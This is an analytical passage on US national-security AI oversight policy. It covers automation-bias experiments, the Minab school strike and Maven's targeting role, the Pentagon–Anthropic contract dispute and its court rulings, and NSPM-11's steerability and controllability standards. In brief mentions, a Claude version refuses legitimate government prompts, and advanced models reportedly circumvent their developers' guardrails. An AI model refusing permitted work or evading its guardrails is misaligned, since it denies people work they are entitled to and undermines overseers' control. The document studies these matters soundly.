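The framework's main oversight clause, training rules and conditions for casualty estimates all relied on trained, accountable people to notice when AI was wrong. Experiments have tested part of this assumption, and wars have tested more of it. The evidence suggests that people can resist bad advice fairly well when they have the means to check it, but that even a conscientious reviewer offers little protection without those means.

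### An aircraft quiz in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested automation bias among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they could see only part of the aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

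In most rounds, participants then got a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers said the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either been extensively tested or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and did so about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The main finding was that how often people switched after AI advice varied with their background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject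 overestimate how much they know.

The experiment compared people who already differed and did not train anyone, so those differences may explain some of the result. If the same pattern holds for training, a one-hour course on AI could make an agency's operators more trusting than before.

The switching rates also measure how often participants changed their minds rather than how often they erred, because much of the advice was correct. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what makes people defer to AI than of whether competent reviewers catch its mistakes.

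### The same quiz at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the quiz to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice themselves.

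Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Considering only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response supports the framework's requirements that operators learn a system's limits and that agencies show them the results of monitoring.

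According to the paper, cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds and civilians in about 45 percent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures are probably too high. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and about four rounds in nine came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 rounds. The paper reports 516, so its count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

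Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training explains the cadets' resistance to wrong advice. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent. They also took the quiz three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had made AI far more familiar.

The quiz was easier than real review in at least two ways. Everyone recorded an answer before seeing the advice, a safeguard an agency could have adopted under the framework's rule against overreliance. No group saw the advice first, so neither experiment can measure how much this safeguard helps. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which gave people practice at doubting it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.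 A good intelligence tool is seldom wrong, so its users may be poorly prepared to catch its errors.

Neither experiment tested whether people notice something that the AI failed to flag, such as a message that a filter discarded.

### One crew that trusted the machine and one that did not

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' organizational habit of relying on the automated settings by default made it worse.

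The Patriot system mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the crew had completed their training, but that the training had focused on generic threats and not on identifying false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot operators had learned to trust the system's software.

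In principle, the framework's training rule addressed this failure well. Training on the system's expected failures, such as mistaking jets for missiles, might have saved the Tornado, but the system's operators would still have had only a minute to apply it.

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Teaching operators to distrust automation in general might have helped the Patriot crew, but it would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes. Operators need to know when a particular system is likely to be wrong and have some way to check.

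### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media gave a higher death toll of 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reported.

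By March 11, a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States at fault in a strike on a school in Iran, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Officials and other anonymous sources have consistently cited outdated intelligence. Military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps.

A general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, then led an independent review and submitted findings in April. In May, Central Command's head said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon still had not released them by late November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). There is therefore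 no published official finding on what part AI played.

Unnamed officials have given conflicting accounts of AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In March, officials said the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology and probably reflected ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources. Bloomberg's later investigation, which EconoTimes summarizes, gave AI a larger role. Its sources said that Maven, the military's targeting software, had recommended the site, that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much, and that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

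These accounts can be reconciled. The false information could have come from an old human-made record, Maven could have carried it onto the target list, and officers could have approved the target because they trusted the list. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but changes the conditions in which people exercise military and legal judgment.

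David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike. He is probably right, since Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. But this does little to defend human review, because nobody who reviewed the target stopped the strike, whether the mistake began with a person or a machine.

They might have done so with better information. Public sources showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, as Semafor reported. But reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the target was military. Several other reports describe warnings that did not reach the right people or did not change their minds:

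- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military missed the analyst's note and its computer systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarized.
- Senior officials bypassed repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, according to CNN's sources in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
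- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

If these reports are accurate, the evidence never reached the person who approved the target, so the strike was not mainly a case of someone accepting AI advice against the evidence. The West Point quiz did not test what happens when the reviewer lacks the evidence, because everyone saw it in the easier rounds.

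The framework was in force at the time, but whether the Pentagon had classed this use of Maven as high-impact is not publicly known.

### Time, caseload and fresh evidence

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval alone may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The warning fits what is known about Minab, and the scale of the war shows why the witnesses were worried about speed.

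The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war on Iran, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about 340 a day. Software had also reduced the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 presumably did clerical work, but some would have looked at the underlying intelligence.

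Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, which makes meaningful human control harder. Early reports suggested that Israeli officers had only seconds to check targets in Gaza from an AI system called Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong. They attribute the controversy to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept before a strike. A commander who accepts weak evidence will approve bad targets even with ample time to review them.

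An invented example shows how much access to fresh evidence could matter. Suppose that one in 500 of the 13,000 targets is a mistake, which makes 26:

- If reviewers can check each target against recent images, and accept wrong recommendations as often as the West Point cadets did, about two mistakes get through.
- If they accept wrong recommendations as often as the civilians did, about five get through.
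- If they have only the same outdated file as the software, nearly all 26 could get through.

The error rates come from a quiz and would not be exactly the same in a war. Still, giving reviewers something to check the AI's output against could easily matter more than choosing better reviewers.

The framework dealt with some of the conditions for good review and left others to the agencies:

| Condition | What the framework required | What it left out |
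|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | "Appropriate" human consideration or oversight | Any minimum time for a review |
| Number of cases | Nothing specific | A limit on each reviewer's caseload |
| Independent information | Checks on the AI's data and realistic testing before use | Evidence for the reviewer that did not come through the AI |
| Training | Knowledge of the product's limits and expected failures, and steps against overreliance | Practice on cases in which the AI is wrong |
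| Power to refuse | Clear accountability, referral to senior leaders and protected channels for reporting problems | Authority for the reviewer to stop an action |

The framework was strongest on training, and the West Point results give some reason to think this would have helped. Tool design also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective tools get people to verify the AI's output independently. Simplistic or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Adding an explanation of why Maven chose a target could therefore make review worse if the officer has no other source.

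The effect of having no power to refuse is harder to judge, because participants in the experiments could reject advice without consequences. An officer who rejects a target may delay an operation and annoy a superior. An organization can also override individual judgment. Kahn and colleagues point out that if official procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the leadership's decision, not from the operator's bias. Better training for operators would not fix those mistakes.

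The intelligence agencies' January 2025 directive gave staff a right to reject AI recommendations, but that right is worth less if people fear using it. According to Egypt Independent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the White House were upset with the Defense Intelligence Agency's leaders after press reports about an assessment that undermined Trump's account of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The agency's director later lost his job. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, analysts may have concluded that reporting unwelcome findings is risky.

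Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that does not assess the results of its strikes can't tell whether its tools are helping. The framework addressed this risk better than it addressed live review, since it required regular monitoring and periodic human reviews of high-impact AI. Those reviews would have been most useful if agencies had compared the AI's recommendations with what investigators later found on the ground.

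### Mistakes that people make without AI

Judging AI-assisted review against a human who never errs would be unfair. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake from August 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. Snipers and a machine-gun team both reported seeing them. Ramos authorized the platoon to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers.

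Ramos had experienced soldiers, air support and several sources of information, and all of them pointed to the same wrong conclusion. Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where they can't judge what people intend.

Lewis's experience also suggests that AI could reduce civilian casualties by challenging assumptions. Such casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", Lewis said, and AI that simply copies existing military tasks can make these mistakes faster. In Minab, even without a better targeting model, a tool that compared old and recent satellite images might have flagged the new walls and prompted a human to look again.

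AI can be a useful check on human analysts even if it is less accurate than they are. Air Force Times cites older Pentagon data in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same object only about 6 percent of the time, and a disagreement between them could trigger a closer look. But when the analyst and the software rely on the same outdated record, they tend to make the same mistake, and their agreement makes the wrong identification look more reliable. Lewis argues that militaries rarely ask developers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so rarely get them.

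## The framework under the Trump administration, January 2025 to June 2026

The framework was in force for about nineteen months, and Donald Trump was president for all but the first three. The minimum practices took effect only during his term, so whether agencies followed them depends on what they did under a president who had not adopted them.

### A Biden directive under a new president

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for a national security memorandum on AI. The revocation did not end that memorandum, NSM-25, because Biden had issued it as a separate directive. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new administration's policy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) overstates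 these terms when it describes the order as terminating all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models.

Whether that review covered NSM-25 was debatable. The memorandum originated in section 4.8 of the revoked order, so an official could have called it an action taken under that order. But under the review, agencies were to change their own actions, and an agency head can't rescind a directive that a president signed. The better reading is that agencies could narrow guidance they had written but still had to follow the framework.

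The deadlines formally remained in force, including the April deadline for the minimum practices and the departments' guidance. In July, several agencies were due to send the President their first report on how they had carried out their assignments under NSM-25. Shaw counted more than 80 assignments in the memorandum. But much depended on whether the White House asked for the work. An official who had read Executive Order 14179 had good reason to doubt that the framework would last, and little reason to spend scarce staff time on it unless someone senior insisted.

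### What Shaw expected to survive

Writing in a personal capacity for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, Shaw predicted in January 2025 that the provisions on bias and discrimination would be removed first. Shaw also noted that Trump could weaken the framework indirectly by changing M-24-10, the civilian rules from which the framework borrowed its list of rights-affecting uses. The Office of Management and Budget replaced M-24-10 that April, which left the status of the borrowed list unclear. But Trump did not edit the framework's own text on bias, and agencies formally had a duty to look for and reduce harmful bias until June 2026.

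Shaw gave the testing and risk-management provisions a better chance of surviving, partly because they placed no mandatory duties on private companies. Trump had also promoted "trustworthy" AI in executive orders of 2019 and 2020. Shaw did not rule out a full repeal if supporters of deregulation prevailed. The provisions lasted sixteen months under Trump, who then repealed the whole memorandum but kept an emphasis on testing. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw "a lot more continuity here than change", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

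Shaw's analysis was less useful on relations with industry. Shaw considered whether conservatives would object to duties that the government placed on AI companies, but the conflict that shaped the June 2026 memorandum began when a company placed limits on the government.

### What agencies are known to have done

Agencies carried out some of the framework's duties. The Department of Defense kept its Chief AI Officer post filled through several changes of personnel, and the intelligence agencies had Chief AI Officers of their own. Avril Haines's January 2025 directive, which built the framework's restrictions into the intelligence agencies' rules, stayed in force under the new administration.

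There is also some evidence of testing. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new version of Anthropic's model Claude before approving it for operational use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Evaluators give the model prompts that mimic real applications and compare its answers with human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work. These evaluations come close to two of the minimum practices, realistic testing and independent evaluation.

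But it does not prove compliance. The account comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, and the Pentagon may have run the same tests under its own AI ethics principles. A model could also pass a general evaluation and still be unfit for ranking targets. The framework required a separate assessment of that use if it was high-impact.

There is no sign of the compliance information that Homeland Security had promised. It is unclear whether the Department of Defense finished the guidance it was drafting in 2024, or whether agencies met the April deadline for the practices or sent the July reports.

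The framework did not require agencies to publish their inventories or July reports, so an agency that met every requirement could have looked the same to the public as one that did nothing. The waiver count had to be public, so its apparent absence is stronger evidence of noncompliance.

The same problem arises with a newer Pentagon committee. Congress required the department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, to prepare policy on advanced AI, including guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence of whether the committee existed, but they noted that the law did not require the department to announce it. Outsiders can't establish whether an agency has assessed and tested its high-impact systems, but an inspector general's audit could, because inspectors general can read classified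 records.

The military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That assurance does not establish whether anyone had tested the tools for that purpose, or what evidence the person approving a strike could see.

### Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026

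On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department. One subsection, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", redefined what the Pentagon meant by responsible AI. It required officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. A vendor that accepted the term could no longer forbid a use that the law allowed.

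Hegseth also wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend. The argument has some merit, because if an enemy's drones can overwhelm a base's defenses, waiting a year for a better model may lead to more deaths than fielding a flawed one.

But the balance between the risks of delay and haste differs between systems, and the framework had required agencies to assess it for each high-impact use. Rushing out a tool that searches repair manuals carries little risk, but a rushed tool that ranks targets could lead to the wrong people being killed, and testing it might take only a few weeks. A general ruling that delay is the greater danger settles the question before staff have looked at the system.

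A defense secretary can't overrule a presidential memorandum, so until June 2026 the Pentagon formally had to follow both the framework and Hegseth's strategy. It could do so because the strategy's contract term applied to vendors, while the framework restricted what agencies did with AI. For example, an agency could buy a model under a contract that allowed any lawful use, but the framework would still bar it from using the model to infer people's religion from their faces.

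The combination still removed a possible outside check. If the agency ignored that ban, the vendor could have objected only by arguing that "lawful" included obedience to a presidential directive, which is far from certain. If a Chief AI Officer waived human oversight for a particular system, the vendor had no contractual basis to insist on it.

A few weeks before Hegseth's memo, Congress had asked for a more balanced approach. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA required the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI contractors and to weigh the drawbacks of slowing down AI against the benefit of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues read the memo as a sign that the department would probably favor speed, and urged Congress to check that the department took the security benefit seriously.

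### How the dispute with Anthropic began

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the district court's order. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. As of January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

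In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. From December, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, emailed each other arguments and draft contract language.

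Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

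Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The war with Iran began on February 28, and Claude reportedly helped plan the first attacks.

### The arguments on each side

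Anthropic defended its limit on weapons by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. It defended the surveillance limit on the grounds that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that had promised to follow the law could still lawfully buy more records of people's movements than human staff could read, and have AI turn them into a profile of everyone in a city.

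Amodei accepted that the military, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The best support for this came from Michael, who said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a crew under missile attack can't stop to call a company, and a military can reasonably refuse any system that might require it.

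Another argument is about democratic accountability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, said that the people "most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The argument is strongest when there are many vendors, because a weapon that relied on models from five companies could be subject to five sets of private rules.

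NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. The immediate disagreement was therefore about who sets the limits. Accepting Anthropic's terms would have had little effect on the department's plans at the time, but the department would have needed the company's consent if it later decided to use Claude for those purposes.

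The government's claim about sabotage was much weaker. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once it is deployed, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The court record does not show what the executive's concern was. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object.

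A model may still refuse a legitimate request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. Testing before deployment can find many such refusals, but probably not all.

### Four measures and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Hegseth had designated it a risk under two laws. By early December 2026 the results were:

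| Measure | Effect | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | All federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked in San Francisco |
| Hegseth's order of February 27 | Military contractors could do no business with Anthropic | Blocked in San Francisco |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Struck down in San Francisco |
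| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Excluded Anthropic from military contracts that the law covers | Upheld in Washington |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and denied the company due process. Lin relied partly on Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. The government's conduct also did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity abilities.

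The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that this advocacy had not caused the company's exclusion. According to the reasoning reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding while the Pentagon kept buying from it, and officials acted only after the company rejected a contract term that they considered essential.

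Katsas also took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the statute did not authorize the designation. She did not reach the free speech question.

The rulings conflict on the government's motive, but they also concern different measures. Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but much less well why Hegseth barred a company that makes boots for the Army from using Claude in its accounts department. Lin ruled on that broader ban, accepting that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but objecting to how far the punishment went.

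On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

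### Why vendor terms are a weak safeguard

Anthropic's proposed limits, which the Pentagon did not accept, were stricter than the government's rules. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, though many require senior review first. The framework, which was still in force during the dispute, barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their rights, but it did not ban mass surveillance as such.

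Those protections would have been hard to enforce. Anthropic can't see the prompts that the Pentagon gives Claude, and its usage policy for the department is purely contractual. If an intelligence unit had secretly used Claude to profile millions of Americans, the company would have learned of it only through a leak. The framework at least required agencies to give their staff protected channels for reporting such use.

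A vendor's terms also cover only that vendor's products. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. Amodei, a competitor, dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. Neither court's ruling would stop the Pentagon from preferring suppliers that ask for fewer limits. Vendors also have a financial reason to ask for fewer, since Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

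Limits set by companies can still be useful. A developer often knows better than its customer where a model fails, and Amodei presented the restrictions partly as a technical warning. The dispute also produced a public record of how the Pentagon tests and buys AI, which the framework's mostly confidential reports did not provide. But that record came from a lawsuit, and few companies would risk losing their largest customer by suing.

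Executive policy has more democratic legitimacy and applies to every vendor's models, but it depends on the officials it is meant to restrain. Hegseth changed the Pentagon's priorities while the framework was in force, and Trump later removed the framework without needing anyone's consent.

Contracts could do more to ensure human oversight. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement expert at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration would have to put its new policy into effect contract by contract. The government can include its own requirements in a contract that has an "any lawful use" term, such as a log of every recommendation and a way for operators to reject it. Congress could also limit which uses are lawful. If a statute required a person to review each target, a strike without that review would not be a lawful use, whichever company had supplied the model.

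## The June 2026 memorandum that replaced the framework

Anthropic's lawsuits against the government were still in court when Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. The memorandum is mainly about getting commercial AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. It ended the framework with one sentence in section 3(f), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That sentence does not name the framework, but the White House had issued the framework to carry out section 4.2 of NSM-25, and no other guidance was more closely associated with that memorandum.

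The rescission took effect immediately, but the new policy for AI in national security systems was not due for another 90 days. When the Office of Management and Budget changed the civilian rules in April 2025, it withdrew M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21 in the same document, so there was no gap.

It is less clear whether the memorandum also canceled rules that agencies had written for themselves, such as the January 2025 directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). "Associated guidance" could conceivably include them. They probably stayed in force, because section 3(e) tells agency heads to update their policies once the new guidance is out, and there would be little to update if section 3(f) had already canceled those policies. But the ODNI directive requires intelligence agencies to follow the framework's restrictions, and it is debatable whether that requirement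 still has any effect now that the framework is gone.

Even after the memorandum replaced the framework, a web page from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, still listed it as a resource in a copy stored on August 25, 2026, probably because nobody had updated the page.

### The four pillars

Trump organized the new policy around four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must look for missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" and give staff the most advanced models "without delay".
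- Adaptation: agencies should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and may customize or build their own where security or the mission requires it.
- Assurance: AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, agencies must test it, and no vendor may be able to switch it off.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

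Adoption and adaptation concern speed and supply. Whatever human oversight NSPM-11 requires comes under assurance and accountability.

Later sections add some practical support. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence must create a training curriculum and propose standard testing methods. A separate roadmap for computing facilities should include a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

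The curriculum overlaps with the framework's training rule but is more general. It has to teach staff to use AI in line with official guidance and to understand what current AI can and can't do. The framework had required operators to learn how the particular product they used was likely to fail. That difference could matter, because in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice more often than those who knew the least or the most.

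### What changed, element by element

The public text of NSPM-11 compares with the framework as follows:

| Element | The framework | NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine bans | Bans on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Changed |
| High-impact list | A general definition and seven listed activities | None | Left to later policy |
| Minimum practices | Twelve for high-impact uses, four more for federal staff | General duties to test AI and train staff | Changed, with details left to later policy |
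| Human review of AI-based decisions | "Appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" | None | Dropped from the public text |
| Waivers of safeguards | Up to one year, renewable, by the Chief AI Officer | None | Dropped from the public text |
| Chief AI Officers | Required, with eighteen duties | Not mentioned | Dropped from the public text, though other rules still require the post |
| Inventories | Yearly list of high-impact uses for the National Security Adviser | Unspecified "reporting requirements" | Left to later policy |
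| Public reporting | Yearly waiver count and lists of added categories | None | Dropped from the public text |
| Weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Left to Directive 3000.09, with an update ordered | Kept |
| Nuclear weapons | No removing the human in the loop | Not mentioned | Dropped from the public text |

Only two of the nine bans have recognizable successors, those on suppressing speech and on tracking people for exercising their rights. The new speech ban is stronger in one way, because it omits the word "unlawfully". The new surveillance ban is weaker than it looks, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal and the word "unauthorized" requires only that someone approve the surveillance.

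NSPM-11 adds a ban on ideological bias, a term it does not define, and drops the duty to look for harmful bias. An agency could still compare a tool's error rates across groups as part of the testing that NSPM-11 requires, but the memorandum does not require that comparison.

The phrase "human oversight" appears once in the memorandum, in a complaint that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for it.

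### Answerable commanders and correctable systems

The framework had assigned specific checks to people, such as the immigration officer who had to make the final decision. NSPM-11 replaces these checks with responsibility in the chain of command and with required properties of the AI itself, which the White House defined in section 6:

| Term | Meaning in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
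| Robustness | It keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed |

NSPM-11's assurance pillar is broader in scope than the framework's minimum practices, which covered only high-impact uses and some uses that affected federal staff. The pillar covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt, and the memorandum contains no procedure for waiving it.

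But an agency can meet the standard of controllability without anyone reviewing individual cases. One example is the insider-threat program in which software suspends people's access automatically and a manager reads a monthly summary. Such a program was hard to reconcile with the framework's demand for "appropriate" human consideration or oversight. It fits the controllability standard well, because the manager monitors outcomes and can restore access to anyone wrongly suspended.

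Corrective action helps much less when the harm is permanent. An agency can restore a security clearance after a month, but it can't undo an air strike. For strikes, monitoring would have to happen before the weapon is released, which the definition does not require.

Steerability is useful to whoever sets the objectives, good or bad. A watchlisting tool that managers had directed at peaceful protesters would be perfectly steerable, and only the accountability pillar would guard against that use. Steerability is also hard to achieve. According to Klare, the administration rethought its approach to AI partly because of evidence that advanced models had circumvented their developers' guardrails. Section 5(d) directs agencies to prioritize research on steerability and controllability, which suggests that the drafters did not regard either problem as solved.

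Under the accountability pillar, commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations", which in that paragraph concern speech, bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. Read literally, the sentence does not cover a strike on the wrong building, though commanders already answer for that under military law. A Pentagon official made the broader claim in June 2026, telling NOTUS that operators and their superiors, rather than the software, must answer for whether the military uses AI lawfully.

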